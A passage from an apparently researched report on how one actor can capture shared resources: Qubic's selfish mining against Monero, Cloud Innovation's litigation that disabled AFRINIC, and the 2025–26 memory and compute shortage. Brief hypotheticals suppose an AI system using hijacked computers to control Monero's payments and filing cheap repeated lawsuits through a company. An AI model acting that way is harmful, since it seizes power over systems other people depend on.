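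Over these periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic got 11,045 blocks accepted, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining. Easier puzzles made up for only part of the early loss. At least eleven times, Qubic also mistakenly mined two blocks on top of the same earlier one, so its own blocks competed with each other.

The miners may still have gained, because Qubic was paying them in its own token. ChainCatcher's *Qubic Releases Monero 51% Attack Experiment Report* cites Qubic's own figure of about $200,000 in rewards paid to miners and network operators in that round. An agent with another source of money can keep up an attack that its mining income alone would not justify. Qubic could do this only as long as people valued its token, which lost 43% of its price between 1 August and 17 October.

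### The reorganisations of August and September

On 12 August, Qubic replaced six blocks of Monero's blockchain with its own. Coinspeaker's *Monero Goes 36 Hours Safe After Qubic Selfish Mining Attacks* reports that 60 blocks were orphaned during the disruption, and that experts advised waiting for at least ten blocks before relying on a payment. CryptoRank's *Monero developers rally behind Publish or Perish fix as Qubic threat looms* mentions a second, nine-block reorganisation that month.

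On 14 September, Qubic released a hidden branch that replaced 18 blocks, so waiting for ten blocks was not enough to make a payment safe. Payments in replaced blocks can usually go into a later block, but according to ForkLog's *Monero Experiences Largest Block Reorganisation in 12 Years* (2025), this reorganisation made 117 of them invalid. MEXC's *Monero Suffers Deepest-Ever Blockchain Reorganization, Invalidating 118 Transactions* (2025) puts the number at 118 and reports that the reorganisation rolled back 36 minutes of payment history. A seller who handed over goods half an hour after being paid could have lost the money.

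A reorganisation this deep does not prove that a pool has a majority. A selfish miner needs to get two blocks ahead and then, with luck, stay ahead while the others find 18, rather than catch up from 18 blocks behind. In Eyal and Sirer's model, a pool with 35% of the mining power that withheld blocks continuously would cause a reorganisation of at least 18 blocks about once every three days. A pool with 28% would cause one about every six weeks. A pool can therefore do serious harm to other users well before it has a majority, even while losing money on the mining itself.

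### How Monero's users and developers responded

Volunteers tried to expose Qubic's hidden blocks. Qubic had to send its miners the data they needed to work on each block, so the volunteers connected to its network, reconstructed finished blocks from the messages and published them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages, but its first scheme was so simple that the volunteers recovered the key. It later left the payments out of the data it shared, so the volunteers could no longer rebuild a full block in time. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the volunteers' efforts reduced Qubic's rewards.

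Riccardo Spagni, who once led Monero's development, proposed "detective mining", according to Bitcoinist's *Monero Eyes ‘Detective Mining’ Defense After Qubic Attack*. Honest pools would use the data that a selfish pool sends its own miners to detect that pool's hidden branch, then build on the branch themselves. This needs no change to Monero's rules, but honest miners would have to extend an attacker's branch, and the defense fails if the selfish pool hides enough of the data.

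In *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, a developer known as tevador suggested reducing the value of blocks that miners publish late. The developer put the attacker's share at around 33% and acknowledged that the proposal could not stop a majority. This limitation is hard to avoid because a majority can win by publishing all its blocks on time.

Checkpoints would give stronger protection but have a more serious drawback. Trusted servers would publish a list of accepted blocks, and computers that followed it would reject any branch that contradicted it, however much work had gone into that branch. *Monero community input needed*, an appeal for comments on the idea, explains that the software had contained this emergency measure since 2014 but that using it would make the currency temporarily less decentralised. In September 2025, MEXC reported that a researcher known as Rucknium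 thought it highly likely that the checkpoints would soon be in use. They would have stopped an 18-block reorganisation, but whoever ran the servers would have had some of the power that people feared Qubic would take.

In April 2026 Qubic began to shift its miners' rewards from Monero to another currency, Dogecoin, according to MetaTrader's *Qubic Starts Dogecoin Mining Phase 2, Shifting Rewards Away From XMR* (XMR is Monero's trading symbol). On 23 April Qubic announced that the move was complete and that "XMR is out". MetaTrader's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3* (2026) reports that specialised machines now mine Dogecoin while the ordinary processors train Qubic's AI system. Those processors could return to mining Monero if it became worthwhile.

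### GHash.io and its promise

In June 2014, eleven years before Qubic's campaign, a pool called GHash.io did briefly hold more than half of the computing power of Bitcoin, a much larger currency than Monero. The pool, which belonged to the London company CEX.IO, did not use its position to take over the currency. According to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*, it first defended its size and said that others should find a permanent solution instead of holding back a popular business.

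The following month, GHash.io met developers, investors and other mining companies in London. *51% Discussion* (2014), the company's summary of the meeting, records that they found no technical solution they could introduce at the time. GHash.io promised to stay below 39.99% of Bitcoin's mining power and, if it came close, to ask miners to move to other pools. No one could enforce this promise. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) noted that the pool had made much the same promise earlier in the year and broken it in June.

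The 40% limit was also too high to make Bitcoin safe. In response to it, Friedenbach calculated that a pool with 40% of the mining power would have a 50.4% chance of reversing a payment, and asked why anyone should accept that. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, such a pool could also take 48% of the rewards.

Jeffrey Smith, an executive at CEX.IO, said the company had invested too much in Bitcoin to ever attack it. Suppose a company's mining machines will earn $50 million over their lifetime, and an attack would bring in $5 million but cut the coin's value by 20%. The company would lose $10 million of future income, so the attack wouldn't be worth it. The same attack would be profitable if the machines were going to earn less than $25 million.

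This probably explains part of GHash.io's restraint, but there were other reasons for it. As a pool, GHash.io depended on members who could leave, and many of them owned machines that would lose value if the coin did. It was also a business with customers, named executives and a known address, so it could expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecution if it attacked the network. Because all these motives favored restraint, we can't tell from one case which mattered most. Its investment in Bitcoin also didn't stop it from growing past half of Bitcoin's mining power.

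### Would an agent with no stake hold back?

Qubic had less to lose than an attacker using specialised mining machines. Zawy (2025) argues in *Qubic attack on Monero* that proof of work is secure only if the hardware has no profitable use elsewhere. A machine built solely to mine Bitcoin loses most of its value if Bitcoin fails, while an ordinary processor can go back to other work. Deshe also blames Monero's reliance on general-purpose hardware, though fewer people can afford to mine with specialised machines.

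Even so, Qubic had a stake in Monero's value, because it was selling Monero's coins to support its own token and a collapse would have cut off that income. Some attackers may want a collapse, for instance because they have bet on the price falling or own a rival currency. Lee and Kim discuss this possibility and find no lasting effect on Monero's price, which ended the period 1% below where it began. Qubic never had a lasting majority, so the campaign can't show whether it would have held back with one.

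Attacks on smaller currencies are better evidence, because any stake the attackers had in those currencies did not deter them. In August 2020, according to Ved, an attacker secretly mined a branch of Ethereum Classic and used it to replace more than 4,000 blocks. DL News lists Ethereum Classic, Bitcoin Gold and Firo among the currencies that have suffered majority attacks, with millions of dollars stolen.

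An AI system running on hijacked computers would have no mining hardware of its own to lose. Ved puts Monero's total speed at about 5.5 billion puzzle attempts a second. If a good desktop processor makes 10,000 attempts a second, the system would need about 550,000 such processors to match all the existing miners combined. That would be a very large break-in, though the machines could be scattered around the world.

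Whether such a system would damage the currency depends on its goal. If the goal were only to stop certain payments, a fall in the coin's price would not matter to it. If the goal were to make money, it would have a reason to keep the currency working. Eyal and Sirer similarly expect a monopolist to accept most payments in order to collect fees and preserve the value of its coins. The system's financial interest would then protect the currency from collapse, but everyone else could make payments only with its permission.

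## The dispute over Africa's internet addresses

Qubic needed computing power to change a record that other people relied on. Ordinary organisations with boards, bank accounts and lawyers keep the record of who holds which internet addresses, so changing or freezing it takes other means. In 2021, AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, tried to withdraw about six million addresses from Cloud Innovation, a member company that still holds them. In the legal fight that followed, AFRINIC lost the use of its bank accounts for twelve weeks and went more than three years without a working board.

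### Why addresses ran short and who hands them out

IPv4, the older format for internet (IP) addresses, allows only about 4.3 billion of them because each is 32 binary digits long. The newer format, IPv6, has far more addresses than anyone is likely to need, but many networks still don't fully support it. A new internet provider therefore usually wants IPv4 addresses as well, and companies with spare ones sell them or rent them out.

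Five regional registries allocate addresses and record who holds them. The oldest dates from 1992 and the youngest, AFRINIC, from 2005 (ASO, 2026). AFRINIC is based in Mauritius and has about 2,400 members, many of them internet providers. The members elect eight of its nine directors, and the chief executive is the ninth. Members and other interested people work out the rules for allocating addresses, much as Ostrom's farmers and fishers made their own.

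A registry's power comes from its record of who may use which addresses. Network operators consult this record, so if the registry deletes a company's entry, other networks may start refusing that company's traffic. The registry itself carries no traffic and can't switch off anyone's network.

In 2017, AFRINIC became the last of the five registries to reach its final large block, of about 16 million addresses. It has rationed those addresses since. From 2020, a qualifying member could get a block of about 1,000.

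### Six million addresses for one member

Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC issued four blocks of addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles and led by Lu Heng, a businessman based in Hong Kong. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* puts the total at 6,291,456 addresses, enough for 6,144 allocations at today's ration of 1,024, or more than two for every member. In 2019, a South African news site valued a different set of African addresses at between $13 and $20 each. At those prices, Cloud Innovation's addresses would be worth roughly $80 million to $120 million.

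Most of the addresses seem to be in use outside Africa. ARIN (2021), the North American registry, noted that Cloud Innovation had described itself as mainly leasing the addresses to others. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* reports that ARIN also checked which networks were announcing them and found that the overwhelming majority were not in use within Africa. Some of the routes came from Hong Kong and the United States.

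AFRINIC (2022) accused the company of "serious breaches of contract". CircleID's *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry*, an opinion piece critical of Lu, sets out the terms AFRINIC relies on. Under these terms, a member may use addresses only for the need it justified in its application, the addresses "are not property", and a member in breach must remedy the breach or return them. ARIN thought AFRINIC appeared to be within its rights to reclaim the addresses, but said this was for the court in Mauritius to decide.

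Cloud Innovation says that it met its contract and that the registry has no right to police how members use their addresses. Lu told the Associated Press in 2021 that AFRINIC was supposed to serve the internet, not Africa. He has since argued that registries hold great power over something valuable but bear almost no liability when they misuse it. Even his critic at CircleID accepts that registries' contracts limit their liability. AFRINIC's history gives members some reason to distrust it. An investigation that began in 2019 found that 4.1 million addresses, unrelated to Cloud Innovation's, had been misappropriated or compromised, and AFRINIC dismissed a senior employee.

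The contract makes it hard for Cloud Innovation to claim that it owns the addresses. It is less clear whether the company broke the contract by renting them to users elsewhere, because that depends on what it wrote in its applications and what AFRINIC accepted at the time. AFRINIC also waited until June 2020, nearly seven years after it issued the first block, to notify the company of a breach.

### The withdrawal and the frozen accounts

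On 10 March 2021, AFRINIC wrote again to say that Cloud Innovation was still in breach, according to an update to members from the registry's chief executive (Kayihura, 2022, *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*). Two weeks later, the company applied for an injunction and got one. *Court Cases*, AFRINIC's list of its lawsuits, shows that a judge ruled in the registry's favour on 7 July. AFRINIC withdrew the addresses, but Cloud Innovation appealed, and on 15 July AFRINIC undertook to respect the earlier injunction until the appeal was over.

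On 23 July, Cloud Innovation applied to freeze AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for its claims. The court froze up to $50 million without first hearing AFRINIC. AFRINIC had less than that, so it lost access to all its money. The court declared the order void on 15 October. In September, the company had also tried to seize all 6.9 million unused addresses that AFRINIC still held, which could have left the registry with none to give anyone else. The court set that application aside within four days.

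AFRINIC won the appeal in February 2022, but by then Cloud Innovation had obtained another injunction. In July, a judge refused to dismiss the company's lawsuits as vexatious, concluding that AFRINIC's determination to end its membership had caused them. In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius*, Lu (2022) wrote that he was fighting AFRINIC's current leadership, not the institution.

### How the registry lost its board

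AFRINIC's bylaws made it vulnerable to vacancies on its board. The board can't act without five directors. The annual meeting, where members elect new directors, also requires five, and four of them must be regional directors. A board with fewer than five directors therefore can't lawfully hold the meeting that would fill its empty seats.

In June 2022, lawsuits by Cloud Innovation and a South African company with business ties to Lu blocked parts of the board election, and almost half the seats stayed empty. The Supreme Court ruled on 30 June that the board was invalid. The chief executive's contract expired in November, with no complete board to renew it. The following March, Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under the court's supervision.

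According to the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), AFRINIC's lawyers had planned to argue at the September 2023 hearing that Cloud Innovation had caused the crisis itself and was not a member of the registry under company law. Cloud Innovation's barrister objected that AFRINIC had no working board, so nobody could have authorised the lawyers to speak for it. They produced a board resolution from 2021, but the judge found it inadequate and excluded them. She also refused to hear a senior employee who wanted to speak for the staff. Only Cloud Innovation's lawyers took part on the last day, when she appointed the Official Receiver and told him to hold an election within six months.

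Benjamin Eshun, one of the last four directors, appealed against the receivership in AFRINIC's name. His appeal delayed the election for more than a year before the court rejected it in October 2024. The judges found that his term had ended ten days before he filed the appeal, and that he couldn't have acted alone anyway, because the board needed five directors. AFRINIC had gone into receivership because it had too few directors, which also left it unable to contest the receivership.

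Cloud Innovation wasn't responsible for all the delay. The receivership it requested came with an order to hold an election, and an appeal from AFRINIC's side blocked that election. The judges called a new board "a matter of utmost urgency" and gave the receiver two months to organise an election, but he missed that deadline as well.

### The annulled election and the second vote

A new receiver took over in February 2025 and called an election for June. By then, the real contest was over control of the new board, according to *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil* (2025), by Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project. The project accused the Number Resource Society, a lobbying group associated with Lu, of campaigning for votes and sometimes buying them.

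On 23 June, several members came to vote and found that somebody had already voted in their names, using powers of attorney that the members said were fraudulent. The receiver stopped the election and later annulled it, explaining that the police had not finished investigating (AFRINIC, 2025). The police were still investigating two alleged forgeries in August 2026, so it remains unclear who was behind the disputed votes.

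Disputed powers of attorney can have the same effect as false identities, because they let one person cast many members' votes. Suppose 480 of the 2,400 members vote, and each votes on every seat. Whoever controls 241 of those votes can choose all eight elected directors, even though about 90% of the members did not support them. Low turnout makes this much easier, since a majority would take 1,201 votes if every member voted.

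In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. It argued that liquidation was the only way to protect the networks that relied on the registry, according to CircleID. *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025), by ISPA, an association of South African internet providers, traces all the litigation between the company and the registry to the dispute over the addresses. The company also asked for interim orders to stop AFRINIC from allocating addresses and to block a second election, but the court refused both.

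The second vote went ahead in September. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of the eight winning candidates. The new board has since granted addresses to some internet providers.

### The questions still before the courts

AFRINIC has resumed some of its normal functions. It held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November 2026, according to ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*. A new chief executive is due to start in January 2027, but AFRINIC (2026) announced his appointment "with the consent of the Receiver", so the board still didn't have full control of the company.

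In May 2026, the Supreme Court made two orders that favoured AFRINIC. According to AFRINIC (2026), one was an interim order against Cloud Innovation after its affiliate Larus had wrongly suggested that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. The other let ICANN join the case about dissolving AFRINIC, in which Cloud Innovation wants to choose the liquidator. Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role* quotes ICANN's position that the addresses are not AFRINIC's assets, so a liquidator couldn't distribute them. CircleID reports that the case is due back in court in February 2027, but the date comes from an unnamed judge and no published order confirms it.

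The two sides also disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a member of AFRINIC under company law, a status that could give it more say over directors than an ordinary address holder has. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that an order of 11 June 2025 directed that the company's name go on the register of members. A week later, according to AFRINIC, ICANN asked the court to make the receiver state publicly that the company's registration was an error. On 19 June, the court said in an oral ruling that Cloud Innovation was simply a resource member, the ordinary kind. An entry dated 9 October 2026 nevertheless put the company's name on the public register, and the receiver demanded that it be removed. Each side can cite a ruling in its favour, and the court has not yet decided which prevails.

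No final judgment has settled whether Cloud Innovation broke its contract or whether AFRINIC may take the addresses back. The main lawsuit, from April 2022, was still pending in April 2026, according to the registry's list. Wilberforce Chambers, a group of barristers in London, describes Cloud Innovation's main claim as shareholder oppression, meaning that those in control of a company treated a shareholder unfairly. A judgment on that claim may not settle whether other members can rent out their addresses.

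### How one member could disable its registry

AFRINIC's list has 91 entries, and Cloud Innovation filed about half of them, including about 25 in 2021. There were fewer separate disputes than entries, because many entries are appeals or related applications. The company withdrew or lost a large share of those it filed. But the registry needed money, a chief executive and five directors to function, so a single successful application against any of these could do a lot of damage. If someone files 20 applications, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

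Delay also favours whoever holds the disputed resource. Suppose each of Cloud Innovation's addresses earns $3 a year in rent, or about $19 million in total, and the lawsuits cost each side $3 million a year. The company would then gain about $16 million from every year of delay, even if it were certain to lose eventually. This doesn't reveal Lu's motives, because a holder that sincerely believed it was in the right would fight just as hard. The registry's legal bill would come to $1,250 per member per year, and winning would bring it no comparable income because it couldn't sell the recovered addresses. Future internet providers would gain the most from a victory, but they aren't members yet and so can't vote on whether to keep fighting.

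An AI system would face the same incentives if it acted through a company. It would still need a person or firm to sue in its name, but it could prepare court applications for much less than a law firm charges, which would make repeated lawsuits worthwhile over much smaller stakes.

The internet in Africa kept working throughout. Routers work whether or not a registry's board meets, and existing holders could keep using the addresses already registered to them. The harm fell mainly on companies that needed something new from AFRINIC. In April 2025, some complained that it was not processing their address applications promptly. Most users noticed nothing, so there was less pressure to end the dispute than a broken cable would have created.

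Cloud Innovation has kept the registry from enforcing its reading of the rules against the company, but it hasn't fully captured the registry. It doesn't set the rules for other members, and its opponents won most of the board seats in 2025. The company could gain much more influence if the court let it choose a liquidator or gave it special rights as a company-law member.

### New rules for replacing a registry

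ICANN's existing policy on registries, ICP-2, adopted in 2001, covers recognising new ones but has no developed procedure for replacing one that fails. AFRINIC's troubles led the registries' joint body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO), to start revising the policy in 2023. *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025), the NRO's draft, covers how registries gain recognition, how they must operate afterwards and how they can lose recognition. The NRO describes these continuing responsibilities as a main difference from ICP-2.

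Under the draft, members can propose that their registry lose its recognition if 25% of them agree. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) keeps that threshold on the grounds that derecognition is a last resort. It adds that a proposal with somewhat less support could still give ICANN or the other registries a credible basis to act. Registries could also trigger an audit of another registry without waiting for its members.

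At AFRINIC, 25% would be about 600 members. One company couldn't honestly reach that number without persuading many others. The threshold gives less protection if somebody can buy votes or forge powers of attorney, so registries would have to check that each supporter had really agreed.

If ICANN could move a registry's work to another organisation, gaining control of the original company would be worth less. But a member that wanted its registry replaced could then help to disable it and cite the failure as grounds for replacement. Cloud Innovation has already proposed a court-supervised handover of AFRINIC's services. The people applying the new rules would need to distinguish a registry that had failed through its own misconduct from one that somebody had prevented from working, and AFRINIC partly fits both descriptions. A policy document can't cancel court orders against the old company,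 so a replacement might also have to deal with those.

The reform is unfinished. By August 2026, the drafters had sent a recommended final version to the NRO's Executive Council, according to CADE's *ASO Address Council submits draft Regional Internet Registry governance framework*. The ASO AC's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Update* (2026) schedules the registries and ICANN to start the approval process in the last quarter of 2026.

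## Buying up memory chips and rented processors

A company can try to buy a large share of the world's memory chips. In October 2025, OpenAI seemed to have reserved about 40% of world output, but the purchases reported since then are far smaller. The 2026 shortage came mostly from many large buyers ordering at once. Smaller buyers still had to pay several times the old price or go without.

### What OpenAI signed in Seoul

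Nearly every computer and phone needs DRAM, the fast memory that holds whatever the processor is working on. AI processors use a more expensive form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked DRAM chips. Both start as wafers, round slices of silicon that manufacturers cut into hundreds of chips.

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with the two largest memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, for its Stargate data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two would expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month", but gave no price or purchase volume. According to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK join Altman’s Stargate AI chip project*, Samsung presented the figure as the most OpenAI was projected to need, while for SK Hynix it was a production target. The letters did not oblige anyone to buy or deliver any chips, according to The Deep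 Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* gets the 40% by dividing OpenAI's future need of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month by the world's expected 2025 capacity of about 2.25 million. Capacity was 2.07 million in 2024, and analysts expected it to grow 8.7% in 2025. If OpenAI reached 900,000 wafers a month only in 2029, and capacity kept growing by 8.7% a year, its share would be 29%.

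The only sizeable direct supply reported since then is much smaller. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026), citing a Korean newspaper that relied on unnamed sources, says Samsung plans to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, in the second half of 2026. That is 100 million gigabytes, or enough for about 260,000 processors with 384 gigabytes each. If a wafer yields 8,000 gigabits of finished HBM4, which is a rough assumption, Samsung would need about 17,000 wafers a month, or 2% of the 900,000.

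OpenAI's total use of memory is higher than this. AI companies also buy memory inside Nvidia processors, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026) notes. Nobody has published a figure for OpenAI's share of those processors.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to South Korea at the end of October 2026 and met about 50 Samsung executives and the chairman of SK Group. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that nobody announced a new memory deal. By then, Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK Hynix had effectively sold its DRAM and HBM through 2029. OpenAI was one of several customers asking for more, which is hard to reconcile with it already controlling 40% of the supply.

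### What happened to everyone else

Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45% to 50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected a further rise of 55% to 60% in the following quarter. Together, those increases would make memory 2.2 to 2.4 times as expensive over six months.

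By the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Buyers were therefore paying about four and a half times as much per unit, though some of that increase reflects a shift towards expensive types such as HBM. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecasts for 2027, which add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

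Because output barely grew, most of the extra memory for data centres had to come from other users. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres would take 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026. Micron, the third large maker, had already closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand, in December 2025. Dell expected to raise its computer prices by 15% to 20%. If memory was a tenth of the cost of making a laptop and its price rose to four and a half times its earlier level, the laptop would cost 35% more to make. Carmakers were worse off because they take a long time to approve parts from new suppliers.

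Some buyers got less memory no matter what they paid. According to the Taiwanese report *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* from UDN, TrendForce found that phone makers were producing fewer phones and that memory makers kept moving capacity to servers. The supply of memory for personal computers may shrink in 2027, according to the same report.

Estimates of the shortage differ widely. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce estimated that supply in 2026 would be only 1% to 2% short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. Both can be right only if Han's sources mean the memory left for ordinary customers after data centres have taken theirs.

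### How much of the increase was due to OpenAI?

A small shortage can cause a large price increase when buyers find it hard to do without the product. Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes buyers cut their purchases by only 0.1%. If demand at the old price grows by a factor d while supply grows by a factor s, the price is multiplied by

(d/s)^10.

Now suppose supply grows by 4%, while OpenAI's orders add 5% to demand and everyone else's add 15%. The price rises to 4.2 times its old level, compared with 2.7 times without OpenAI's orders. These figures are invented, apart from the growth in supply, but they show that one buyer can make a shortage much worse without being its main cause.

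The timing suggests that something like this happened. The price of DDR5, a common type of DRAM, began a fourfold rise in July 2025, about three months before OpenAI signed the letters, according to Colville (2026) in *OpenAI’s RAMpage*, a newsletter from an American anti-monopoly group. In late 2025, American cloud companies also began placing orders early, according to Evertiq. Four of them (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet) were expected to spend roughly $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024, as CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports. Memory takes about a third of data-centre spending, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Altman meets Samsung executives as chip crunch deepens*, so those four companies would spend more than $200 billion on it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts the share higher,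 at 47%, for the big cloud companies in 2026. Some of that spending results from the high prices rather than causing them.

The letters may still have affected the market beyond OpenAI's own purchases. Customers who believed that 40% of the supply was gone had a reason to order early, and memory makers had a reason to move production towards data centres. The Deep Dive takes this view and treats the end of Crucial as a sign of the shift, though Micron attributed that decision to AI demand in general.

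Colville also repeats a report that Samsung and SK Hynix each knew nothing of the other's deal. That is hard to reconcile with the joint announcement the two companies made with OpenAI after Altman had met both chairmen. They may instead have been surprised by the volumes.

In March 2026, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle dropped a plan to expand their data centre in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to 2. An analyst had predicted that memory prices would ease if OpenAI scaled back, but prices kept rising. This only partly tests the prediction, because OpenAI was also building elsewhere. The letters probably made the rush in late 2025 worse, but they are unlikely to explain most of a price increase that seems to have begun before them and continued for a year.

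### The shortage of processors to rent

The price of renting processors also jumped. In April 2026, an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then among its most advanced, cost $4.08, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. These figures are from the data company Ornn, as reported in *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

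Longer contracts can shut out a small customer more effectively than higher prices. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. At $4.08 an hour each, eight chips cost about $286,000 for one year and $858,000 for three. A start-up with enough money for one year might have to commit to spending three times as much, for chips it may not need by the third year.

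AI companies rationed their computing power. Anthropic limited use on weekday mornings, and its service for programmers was down for almost 23 hours over 90 days (98.95% availability). Commercial services usually promise 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free up processors. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that GitHub and Windsurf, which sell AI tools to programmers, also introduced new limits.

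The shortage continued into the autumn. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan in September, and in late October Microsoft said that demand for its AI infrastructure exceeded capacity, according to TechRadar. *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026) reports an executive's claim that the shortage has spread to ordinary processors and memory while customers leave much of what they rent idle. The executive's company sells software to fix that problem.

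No single buyer appears to have caused this shortage. OpenAI's finance chief said she spent a lot of time looking for last-minute compute, so even one of the largest users couldn't get all it wanted. The cloud companies that own most of the world's AI chips were better placed because they could use the chips themselves or rent them out at the higher price.

In October 2026, Altman called it "quite terrible" for scarce DRAM to sit in people's own computers and be used 5% of the time, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. He is right up to a point, because memory used half the time does ten times as much work as memory used 5% of the time. But people who give up their own memory and rent a share of someone else's depend on the owner's prices and limits, and Altman's own company had just been turning subscribers away. After a backlash, he said that he wanted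 people to have as much memory as they liked and that he had long argued for making more of it, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*.

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in a similar way. PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, holds auctions to secure power stations' availability for a future year. Its independent market monitor has blamed data centres for much of the recent increase in auction prices. All customers share the cost, whoever caused the increase. Suppose 100 units of capacity cost $100 each, and data centres then need 3 more, which pushes the price to $200. The total bill rises from $10,000 to $20,600. The data centres pay $600 of that increase, and customers whose use hasn't changed pay the other $10,000.

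### Raising rivals' costs

Some companies deliberately raise their rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive its rivals out and hopes to win the money back later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, because they have to charge more or sell less, and it can profit even if they all stay in business.

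The difficulty is that a company that bids up the price of an input usually has to pay more for it too. In the model of four users sharing a resource, each gains 5.76 when nobody has any costs. Suppose that one of them can raise the other three's costs by 3 per unit, but that its own cost rises by c. Its gain is then

(4.2 − 0.8c)².

| Rise in the others' cost | Rise in its own cost | Its gain |
|---|---|---|
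| 0 | 0 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 17.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.24 |

The strategy is profitable as long as the agent's cost rises by less than 2.25, which is three quarters of the increase it imposes on the others. If everyone's costs rise equally, the agent ends up worse off.

A buyer can create such a gap by signing a long contract before the price rises. Some large server customers seem to have done so, since UDN reports that price limits in long-term contracts kept some sellers' server prices behind the market in late 2026. Those contracts gave the buyers an advantage over companies paying the current price, whether or not they intended it. OpenAI has not announced such a contract, and the letters of intent contain no published price, so there is no evidence that it pays less than its rivals.

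An advantage of this kind is not necessarily illegal, or even harmful overall. In *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, Salop (2005) distinguishes overbuying to raise rivals' costs from a rarer and cruder practice, "naked" overbuying, in which a company buys an input only to keep it from others and then throws it away. In a presentation to American competition officials, Salop proposed testing whether the purchases are artificially large, whether they harm rivals, whether the buyer gains power over the price of the final product, and whether consumers lose more than they gain. He was most worried about naked overbuying and warehousing, or storing an input instead of using it.

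Colville suspects OpenAI of something like warehousing, because early reports said it would take raw wafers rather than finished chips. A stockpile of wafers would be strong evidence of this. But the supply reported for 2026 is finished memory for a processor that OpenAI meant to launch by the end of the year, which looks like ordinary use. It would also be hard to show that the cloud companies buy more than they need, because they are turning customers away.

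### The Weyerhaeuser test for predatory buying

American courts apply a stricter test to predatory bidding, which the Supreme Court set in a 2007 case about logs. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill in the Pacific Northwest, accused its larger rival Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of logs until Ross-Simmons could no longer make a profit. Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the region's alder logs, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc*. A jury sided with Ross-Simmons, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the $79 million judgment.

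The Supreme Court's *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007) describes predatory bidding as a two-stage plan. The buyer first bids so high for an input that its rivals can't survive. Once they are gone, it uses its power as the main remaining buyer to push the input's price down and recover its losses.

According to LexPlug's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co. Case Brief*, a plaintiff must prove both that the bidding raised the cost of the buyer's product above the revenue from selling it and that the buyer has a dangerous probability of recouping its losses through its power over the input market.

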